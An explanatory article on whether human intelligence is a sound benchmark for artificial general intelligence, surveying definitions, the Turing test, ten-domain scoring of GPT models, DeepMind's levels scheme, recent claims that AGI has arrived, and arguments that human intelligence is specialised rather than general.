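# Whether human intelligence is a sound benchmark for artificial general intelligence

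## What it means to measure AI against humans

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks, not just one, such as playing chess. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be, how well the system must perform, and whom it should be compared with. Most people who define AGI settle all three with the human yardstick, which means using human ability as the standard. They count a system as generally intelligent when it can do what people do at least as well as people do it.

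Companies now claim to have built AGI, although there is no agreed definition of it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that he named no definition, test or threshold. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* observes that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lacks faculties that others treat as essential.

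Contracts and laws also depend on the term AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement, as revised in October 2025, requires an expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Some governments mention AGI in their AI strategies. The computer scientist Pei Wang, interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, thinks it is "simply impossible" to write one regulation that fits every definition.

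### General intelligence, AGI and human-level AI

"General intelligence" has two senses, and one can apply without the other. The sense used in psychology goes back to Charles Spearman, who in 1904 proposed a factor he called g. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and g is the name for whatever lies behind that pattern. This is a claim about how people differ. It would also hold for a species that could do only six things, as long as individuals who were good at one were usually good at the rest.

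AI researchers mostly use "general" to mean breadth, or how many kinds of task a single system can handle, including tasks for which nobody prepared it. Evidence for g, the general factor that some psychologists infer from correlations between people's test scores and others dispute, therefore does not settle whether human abilities are broad. A few writers do apply the psychologists' sense to machines. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, describe AGI as a reflection of the variance shared by AI systems' scores on different tasks. Finding AGI in this sense would require correlations across many systems, so a single model's results would not be enough, however good.

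The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term AGI in 1997. It caught on in the 2000s among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to building systems that excelled at single tasks. Their standard example was Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not apply that skill to anything else unless people substantially reprogrammed it. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) compared this reprogramming to performing brain surgery on someone before each new sort of task. They wanted systems with "the broad range of general intelligence found in humans".

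Generality describes how wide a system's abilities are, and "human-level" describes how good they are. Musser treats these as separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A system could in principle be general and still be worse than a person at everything it tried.

People often treat AGI and human-level AI as the same thing, partly because humans are the only example of general intelligence that most people would accept without argument. Anyone listing what a general system should do therefore ends up listing what people do. The human standard is also convenient, because a definition needs one cut-off for breadth and another for performance, and "as well as a human" seems to supply both. The press also uses the terms interchangeably. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecast AGI within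 two to three years, Tom's Guide ran the headline *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", and the researchers around Goertzel always expected machines to pass it.

### Four jobs for the human yardstick

People who argue about using humans as a benchmark for AGI often have different uses in mind. A definition of AGI can use humans in at least four ways, and each requires something different of them.

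One use of the human comparison is to give the term "general intelligence" its meaning. A person who cannot define general intelligence can still recognise a clear case. A 2026 comment in the journal *Nature*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, relies on this when it treats humans as paradigm examples of general intelligence and says that a pocket calculator lacks it, however good it is at arithmetic. For this purpose, humans only have to be a clear case, and there may be wider or better ones. But pointing to a person does not settle which of the person's features count. Breadth presumably does, but it is unclear whether having a body or learning from a handful of examples does too. Defining the standard as "tasks that typically require human intelligence" does not help. Gignac and Szodorai object that this is circular as long as human intelligence itself has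 no definition, and that it describes a goal for AI more than it defines anything.

Human performance can also provide the scale for a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments in which the player gets no instructions in words and has to work out the goal by exploring. Its developer, ARC Prize, compares the number of actions an AI system takes with a human baseline, which is the performance of a sample of people on the same test. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Engineers rated steam engines in horsepower without supposing that a horse was the ideal engine, and a human baseline can work in the same way. It has to be steady and familiar, but it can serve as a scale whether or not humans are truly general.

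Measuring AI against humans can be misleading. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, warns that human tests are designed to distinguish between people or to judge whether a person is fit for something. Such tests need not check abilities that every human candidate has, but a machine may lack those very abilities. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute similarly writes in Scientific American that a machine with a given exam score will not necessarily be able to do what a person with the same score could. ARC Prize cautions against treating even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

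Humans also prove that general intelligence is possible, at least to the extent that they have it. A brain is a physical object, so some physical object can do whatever brains do. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM reasoned along these lines when he contributed to McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues' *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955). He wanted a machine that showed originality, and he thought it reasonable either to find out how the brain does this and copy it, or to pick a class of problems that require originality and try to write a program to solve them. He thought either approach would probably succeed eventually. The first makes sense only because a working example already exists. One example is enough to prove that something is possible, and it need not be typical or admirable. But the existence of humans does not show that anything more general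 than a human is possible.

The last use of the human benchmark is to mark danger, since some people expect serious trouble to begin around human-level AI. OpenAI included such a marker in its Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018. It promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most valuable work, so the timing of the promise depends on a comparison with humans.

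Human-level performance may be a poor warning sign of dangerous AI, even if humans are good proof that general intelligence can exist and the median test-taker is a good unit for measuring it. In the week of Brockman's announcement, OpenAI also named Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Axios, this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The critical level is a capability threshold, a specified dangerous ability that triggers safeguards once a system reaches it, and OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers. Applying the threshold didn't require deciding whether Astra equalled a human overall, and a system could reach it while remaining worse than a child at many other things.

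### From the imitation game to paid work

Alan Turing used people as a baseline for machines before artificial intelligence had a name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) declined to define "think" because looking for its meaning in common usage would amount to taking an opinion poll. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the score it has to match is the interrogator's error rate with two humans. Turing expected that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

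Turing also raised an objection to his own test. A man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, so it seems unfair to make a machine pretend to be a man. The machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing thought this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. That is true, but it means that failing the test shows very little, even though passing counts in the machine's favour. One of his sample answers shows how odd it is to make a machine imitate human weaknesses. The player, told to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about half a minute and gives 105621, which is a hundred too low. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the result barely made the news, according to Scientific American.

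In the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, which gave the field its name, McCarthy and colleagues started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They planned to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". That phrase uses humans to identify the problems, but the proposal doesn't set a score to reach or require machines to pass as human. A mailing list circulated after the summer project comes closer to a definition, describing the problem as making a machine "behave in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving".

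Half a century later Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed replacing Turing's conversational test with an "employment test", in which programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. In a 2005 article that Adams and colleagues quote, he argued that real human-level AI would mean that most of the tasks people perform for pay could be automated. His later lecture slides list some of these jobs, including physical work such as housekeeping and desk work such as financial examination and computer programming.

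Thousands of special-purpose machines could together pass a test of this kind by taking over most paid work, even if none of them were general. To rule this out, Nilsson asked for systems that could learn, and be taught, any of the thousands of jobs that people can do.

OpenAI's Charter also ties AGI to work, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition adds a requirement for autonomy and raises the standard from matching people to outperforming them. It excludes abilities that nobody pays for, however much intelligence they take. It also leaves Nilsson's loophole open, because the plural "systems" means that no single system has to do all the work.

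The company's wording has also varied. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems "generally smarter than humans", a claim about ability that does not mention work. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but it did not define AGI.

*How to test for artificial general intelligence* offers a more recent proposal, the "Turing-AGI Test", which combines Turing's use of a judge with Nilsson's use of jobs. The judge designs several days of work at a computer, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Turing's test needed only a person who could hold a conversation, so both the task and the humans used for comparison have changed.

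### Two objections

One objection is that human intelligence is specialised rather than general. Different problems need different abilities, and some of those abilities work against each other. The psychologist Alison Gopnik concludes in Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural".

According to the objection from destructiveness, human intelligence is a poor model for a machine to match because humans have gained the power to destroy faster than the restraint to handle it.

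The objection from specialisation concerns what humans can do, and the objection from destructiveness concerns how they use those abilities, so either could be right while the other is wrong. They also affect different uses of the human benchmark. If human abilities are narrow, people are a doubtful basis for defining "general", though test designers can still use them as a unit of measurement. If human abilities are broad and people misuse them, humans can still serve both purposes, and the case for treating human level as a mark of danger may even grow stronger.

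## The case for defining AGI by human abilities

Defining AGI by human abilities has the advantage of starting from a clear example. Almost everyone accepts that an ordinary adult is generally intelligent, except the few who, like Gopnik, think that nothing is. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls humans "the only existing example of general intelligence" and bases its definition on them for that reason. People can also test new definitions against this example. A definition that excludes most adults, or includes pocket calculators, is wrong. Even a definition that never mentions humans needs some such test, and it is hard to see what else could provide one.

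Psychologists have also been measuring human abilities for more than a century. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that Spearman's general factor, g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores on a set of mental tests. Independently built test batteries yield factors that correlate above 0.95. Psychologists still disagree about what causes g. Spearman imagined something like mental energy, while Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern could arise simply because different tests draw on overlapping processes. This dispute matters less for defining AGI than the list of abilities that the testing produced, which nobody designed to favour a particular company's product.

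The list misses any ability that everyone has to the same degree, however much it matters. Psychologists found the listed abilities through factor analysis, a statistical method that finds patterns in how people's scores differ, and an ability that everyone shares equally produces no differences. Davis's worry about human tests therefore applies to any AGI test that simply reuses those tests.

Another argument for defining AGI by human abilities is based on AI's effect on work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists software development, legal analysis, clinical diagnosis and drug discovery among the fields in which AGI could automate cognitive tasks, though it calls the effect on jobs and wages contested. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd argues that the human level is a natural threshold because an AI narrower than a person remains a tool that makes people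 more productive, while one that could do almost everything a person can do would be more like an addition to the workforce. Such an AI could also speed up the development of its successors by doing AI research.

Todd uses the human level as a benchmark because of what would follow from reaching it, not because he treats humans as an ideal of intelligence. His argument requires AI to match nearly all human abilities. Yet he grants that a system could transform science while being unable to do most other jobs. Such a system would have many of the effects he cares about without being AGI.

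### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI system as AGI if it equals or surpasses a "well-educated adult" in both versatility (the breadth of its abilities) and proficiency (how good it is at each one). Their standard is a single person, so a system doesn't need the pooled knowledge of everyone with a degree. They leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors".

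They also deny that their measure predicts automation, and point out that an iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. The argument about work therefore gives their definition little direct support. A definition based on work would have its own difficulty because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, someone has to decide which tasks qualify and how many make up "most".

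To turn their definition into a measurement, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major clinical intelligence tests have moved towards this theory since the late 1990s. The researchers took ten broad abilities from it and gave each a weight of 10 per cent, and they define AGI as a system that scores 100 per cent. They divided each broad ability into narrower ones and described tasks for each. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each.

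The table lists the ten domains, a typical task for each, and the published scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain (10 points each) | Typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
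| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
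| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. This is a jagged profile, in which a system is far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. Neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding hallucination (inventing facts).

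These results are for older models. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the same two on their project page. Todd expected the later GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 per cent. Todd also guessed that even 100 per cent would not be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to test.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, gave no definition of AGI when he announced in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived" with GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, objected to this. But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that Marcus then argued from ten requirements in one of his bets, several of them closer to superintelligence, instead of from the definition he had helped write.

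Newer scores may be scarce partly because of how the scheme works. It describes tasks, and people grade a system by hand with the best tests they can find, rather than running a program on each new model. This should help the scheme outlast any fixed set of questions, and graders can reword a question to catch a system that has trained on the answer. However, two graders can reach different totals for the same system.

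### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that gets full marks in nine domains, worth 10 points each, and zero for storing new memories. It would score 90 per cent, but they say it would have a form of amnesia. It could not remember tomorrow what a colleague taught it today. A system with nine points out of ten in every domain would get the same score and would probably be far more useful to an employer. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit what it can do, but adding up the quality of the parts does not measure what such an engine can do.

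Averages cause less trouble with people because human abilities tend to correlate, so someone with top marks in nine domains is very unlikely to get zero in the tenth. AI models' scores correlate even more closely than people's. Krakauer analysed the results of 19 language models on the same five tests and found that a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. He concludes that AI models show general intelligence in the psychologists' sense of the term.

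But his five tests covered knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. None tested whether a model could store a new memory, the worst gap in GPT-5's profile, so the correlations are no evidence about that ability. Krakauer notes that the correlations also arise partly because later models are better than early ones at everything. On a set of four tests, the factor's share fell from 92 per cent among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among four released after September 2024. With so few models, the fall is only suggestive.

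In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) proposes an average that is lower when a system's scores are uneven. Fourati raises each score to a power p, takes the mean, and then takes the p-th root. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Low scores count for more as p falls. The formula becomes the geometric mean at 0 and the harmonic mean at −1, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's measure is the average of the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. A system that scores 90 in every domain gets 90 whatever p is, but GPT-4 drops from 27 per cent to 7 per cent, and GPT-5 from 58 per cent to 24 per cent. Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total.

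These lower figures depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 per cent corresponds to a memory storage score of one-millionth of full marks. A score of one-hundredth would raise the mean to about 39 per cent, yet no memory test could distinguish a system with one score from a system with the other. Fourati also argues that the new scores are closer than the old ones to the models' results on hard reasoning tests, such as the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which GPT-5 scored roughly 10 to 18 per cent, depending on the version. This comparison is weak support because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another.

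*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, in which strengths can't make up for weaknesses at all. It groups abilities into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and sets a threshold for each. A system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family passes that family's threshold. This rule would exclude the amnesic system. However, the level labelled "AGI" also requires sustained self-improvement without human help, which goes well beyond matching a person's range of abilities.

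The choice of formula doesn't affect which systems count as AGI under the definition, because a system with full marks in every domain scores 100 on any of these averages. The formulas differ only in how they score incomplete systems, and someone who wants to know how far along such a system is can look at all ten domain scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

A more serious problem is that hardly anyone would score 100 per cent. The sample questions cover the role of Iran's Guardian Council, the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and an integral, and plenty of well-educated adults would miss at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that full marks describe a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. The scoring therefore compares systems with an idealised adult rather than the well-educated one in the definition.

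### Placing systems among real people

Percentiles avoid that problem because they compare a system with actual people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed a scheme at Google DeepMind that rates performance and generality separately. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, there are five levels of performance above "no AI":

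- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

The scheme classes generality as either narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of the table that classes Deep Blue and the Go-playing program AlphaGo as virtuoso but narrow. The Decoder reported that the scheme's creators placed GPT-4 at the emerging level when the scheme came out, and Todd writes that their 2025 update still hadn't moved current systems up to competent.

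Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it or whether anyone has deployed it. Physical skills add to generality but aren't required. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a general system needs metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for clarification.

The levels make it harder to use the term "AGI" without specifying how well a system performs, but they do less to specify how broad its abilities are. In *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as a yes-or-no matter and propose five levels of it. A jagged system, competent at most things and hopeless at a few, doesn't fit comfortably under either "narrow" or "general". A system's performance level also depends on which people it is compared with, and the scheme switches from unskilled people at the bottom level to skilled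 adults above it.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to measure that progress and criticizes existing efforts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. It lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

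Evaluators would first test a system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty, preferably unpublished ones, and an independent party would check the results. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues don't combine the ten percentages into one score. They say that a system below the median in even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks, and that one above the median in all ten can match at least half the sample.

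Most people would fail a standard that required them to be above the median in all ten faculties. If scores follow a bell curve and the faculties correlate at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would meet it. That correlation would produce a general factor of about the size psychologists usually find. A system that met the standard would have more even abilities than nearly all the people in the sample.

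So far this is a plan, and its example profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are missing for large parts of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also accept that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have abilities that are not on the list. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, is an existing example.

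The two schemes also treat workarounds differently. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses one strength to cover for a missing ability, such as holding a very long text in working memory because it can't store anything permanently, or searching the web because it can't trust its own recall. They think this creates an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and let the human participants use the same tools. They admit that a system that looks up a historical date has shown only that it can search. A system that keeps good written notes might therefore do well under Burnell and colleagues' scheme and badly under Hendrycks and colleagues'. The underlying disagreement is about whether AGI has to do what people do or has to have the abilities people use to do it.

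### Whether AI already qualifies

In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) treat humans as paradigm cases of general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition of AGI, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and conclude that AGI is already here. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science.

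In the passages that Daily Nous quotes, they argue that people judge one another's understanding by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates, and they think fairness requires treating machines the same way. Philosophers call this reasoning inference to the best explanation. When a stranger holds a sensible conversation, proves a theorem and gives good advice, general intelligence explains all of it better than luck or trickery would.

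In an article for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest is the level of the Turing test, which requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real humans. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that leading language models have met the lower two tiers, and that the third can't be necessary for general intelligence because few humans would meet it.

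They support this by listing what general intelligence does not require. It doesn't have to be perfect or cover every field, since no individual's intelligence meets either standard. It doesn't need a brain-like design or abilities beyond those of humans. They don't require autonomy either, and give the example of an oracle that answers correctly but only when asked. They also leave out learning speed, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

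Their verdict came only a few months after Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent, although both groups compared AI with people. The tiers are based on what a system can do, while the ten-domain profile also shows what it can't. In early 2026, Todd listed things that AI still did worse than almost all humans, including managing a project for more than a couple of days and learning from experience over more than about a week.

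Memory is the clearest point of conflict. Fourati holds that an AI that fails completely at long-term memory "cannot be considered 'general'". David Duffy, commenting at Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that makes it hard to form new memories, and does not think such deficits rule out general intelligence. Duffy seems right about patients, since few people would say that a witty, well-read person with amnesia had lost general intelligence. But few employers would expect that person to do most jobs. *Turing cycles*, a short reply to the *Nature* comment, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in one sense and not in another. That is a fair answer when the question doesn't specify which human abilities count.

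The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the definition itself. In his comment at Daily Nous, he imagines an enormous look-up table that pairs every possible typed conversation with a suitable next reply. A machine that only searched this table could handle any task done through a keyboard. Nobody would call the machine intelligent, though the people who made it might be, so he concludes that intelligence can't just be producing the right outputs.

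This objection works against a definition in terms of tasks, but less well against an argument from evidence. A look-up table of that kind would be larger than the visible universe, so it is not a serious rival explanation when a real system answers new questions well. Maudlin grants the point about size but thinks it irrelevant, because he only wants to show that an unintelligent system could in principle give good answers. He adds that language models prove such a system need not be so large, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues dispute.

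Maudlin has a better argument about background knowledge. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, good answers from a person are strong evidence of intelligence because everyone knows roughly what people are like. Good answers are weaker evidence when they come from a computer that engineers built to produce them. Maudlin says that taking this background into account is sound reasoning, not bias against machines.

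Maudlin is surely right that the inference should use all the evidence. But he ties intelligence to humans even more closely than Chen and colleagues do. He thinks people understand intelligence through what they themselves do, so another being is intelligent if it produces its behaviour in an "appropriately similar" way. He doesn't say how similar is enough, and he admits that nobody knows how humans produce their behaviour, so there is no way at present to tell whether a machine meets his standard.

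In another comment at Daily Nous, Daniel Story argues that the authors are inconsistent. They define AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but when critics reply that some of those tasks involve moving and acting in the physical world, the authors call the demand for a body "an anthropocentric bias". They point out that people would credit a disembodied alien that spoke to us by radio with intelligence, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his. Story answers that the alien might well be intelligent, but it would not have AGI by the authors' own definition, because it would lack motor control, which he counts as a core human cognitive ability.

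The authors could say that "almost all" tasks leaves room for exceptions, or that moving a body isn't cognitive. Others who define AGI by human abilities disagree about how to treat movement. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills, Morris and colleagues count them as an optional extra, and Burnell and colleagues list motor control under generation. Any of these choices would make the definition consistent, but none follows from observing humans alone, because humans can both reason and move their bodies. Anyone who calls reasoning essential and a body inessential must already have some idea of general intelligence that doesn't come from listing what people do.

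Will Conner, also at Daily Nous, thinks the charge of bias doesn't apply to serious defenders of embodiment anyway. They think general intelligence involves responding to feedback from an environment, but they don't require a human body, and many of them would call some molluscs intelligent. Hawking isn't a counterexample to their view, because he had a body and made his own decisions. Conner adds that the alien example shows only that a being without a body could be intelligent, while the comment's argument requires it to be generally intelligent.

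The argument depends on the assumption that humans have general intelligence, which Kenny Easwaran singles out in the same discussion at Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues make this assumption. They call the view that nobody has general intelligence coherent and interesting, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". They think Turing would have made the same assumption. Easwaran isn't convinced. He says Turing had an exact idea of universality for computers: a universal machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. But it isn't clear to Easwaran that Turing would have applied the idea to intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also assume that humans have general intelligence when they call humans the only existing example. Their tests can't support this assumption, because they took the list of abilities to test from humans.

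## The argument that human intelligence is not general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is "not general in any meaningful way". Their co-author Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks and was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta.

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two things people mean when they call humans general. One is that an educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can train for almost any task, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues think both claims are circular, because they define generality by what humans do and then present humans as the best example of it. They criticize Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult"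 standard for the same reason, and also call it unnecessarily narrow.

Defining a term by reference to humans isn't circular in itself. Scientists once defined the metre by a metal bar kept near Paris, and the definition worked. But nobody could learn anything about the bar from the fact that it was a metre long. Likewise, if "general" means "like humans", then humans are general by definition, and any claim that their abilities are broad needs separate evidence.

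### Evolution and blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues start with evolution, which favoured the skills people needed to survive in the physical world. An organism that gets better at living in one niche often gets worse at living in others. They conclude that humans are extremely good at adapting, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address".

That range is hard to define. None of our distant ancestors had to solve an equation or land an aircraft, yet people learn to do both. Either the range includes these tasks and is very broad, or people can adapt to tasks outside it. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that algebra and flying rely on older abilities, such as planning and spatial reasoning. But abilities that carry over to tasks nobody had faced before are much of what people mean by general intelligence.

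They also argue that people feel general because people can't perceive their own blind spots. In *Yann LeCun*, an AI Podcast interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun said that people are general with respect to everything they can imagine, which is a tiny part of what is possible. In *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the street light because it is easier to see there. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can do, since including others would be pointless.

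This is a fair criticism of the tests, because someone could get full marks on every human test ever written and still lack abilities that none of them covers. But people have discovered some of the abilities they lack by other means. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which people discovered by studying animals that use it.

### Chess and Moravec's paradox

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time, is not good at chess. Computers play far better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. He is good only in comparison with other people, who are bad at chess. LeCun makes the same point in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, saying that if humans had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat them at chess. Elsewhere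 he has attributed this weakness to limited memory, since a strong player has to explore a branching tree of moves and replies, and people can't hold enough of it in their heads.

The chess example shows how well people play, not how broad their abilities are, since people can learn chess. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves argue that specialists beat generalists when resources are limited. They expect an AI that can fold both proteins and laundry to be worse at protein folding than a specialist. By the same reasoning, a general mind should lose at chess to a machine that only plays chess. Carlsen would lose to the computer whether or not human intelligence was general, so his losses don't show which is true.

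Their other example is Moravec's paradox, that some tasks people find easy, such as walking, are much harder to program than tasks people find hard, such as chess. Yampolskiy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. In it, advancing computers are like a flood that covers the lowest ground first. LeCun recalls that people once had careers filling in tables of logarithms, and that science fiction writers imagined testing a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral.

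Moravec's paradox shows that how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes. Walking feels easy because evolution equipped people for it, which supports the claim that humans have specialised equipment. But the paradox doesn't show that their range is narrow, because people can be much better than computers at some tasks and much worse at others and still be able to do a wide range of tasks.

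### Tasks that no human can learn

Yampolskiy sets out to prove that a human-level AI would not be AGI. He imagines a company whose new AI system fails when a customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. The company explains that the system is human-level and that most people can't do these things either.

His proof depends on a strict definition, under which an agent is general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. An agent that meets this standard only in some areas has what he calls "limited domain generality". He puts humans in this group, along with dolphins, elephants and mice, whose areas partly overlap with those of humans. To show that humans fall short, he needs only one task that something else can learn and no human can. He lists several that specialised AI systems could do in 2020, such as estimating what a person looks like from a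 recording of their voice, working out a password from the sound of typing, and predicting someone's age, sex and smoking status from an image of the retina. When it is unclear whether people could learn a task, he suggests using their rate of learning to estimate whether 120 years would be enough.

He also uses a thought experiment from LeCun's interview with Fridman. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut the fibres from one eye and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. LeCun is certain that the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation were done in infancy. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to nearby neurons, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would now arrive far apart.

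This is a prediction, not an experimental result, but it supports the argument better than the chess example does. The scrambling destroys no information, and an artificial neural network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer would learn from scrambled pictures as well as from ordinary ones. It would usually do worse on ordinary pictures than a network with local connections, so the human arrangement handles fewer kinds of input but performs better on those found in the real world.

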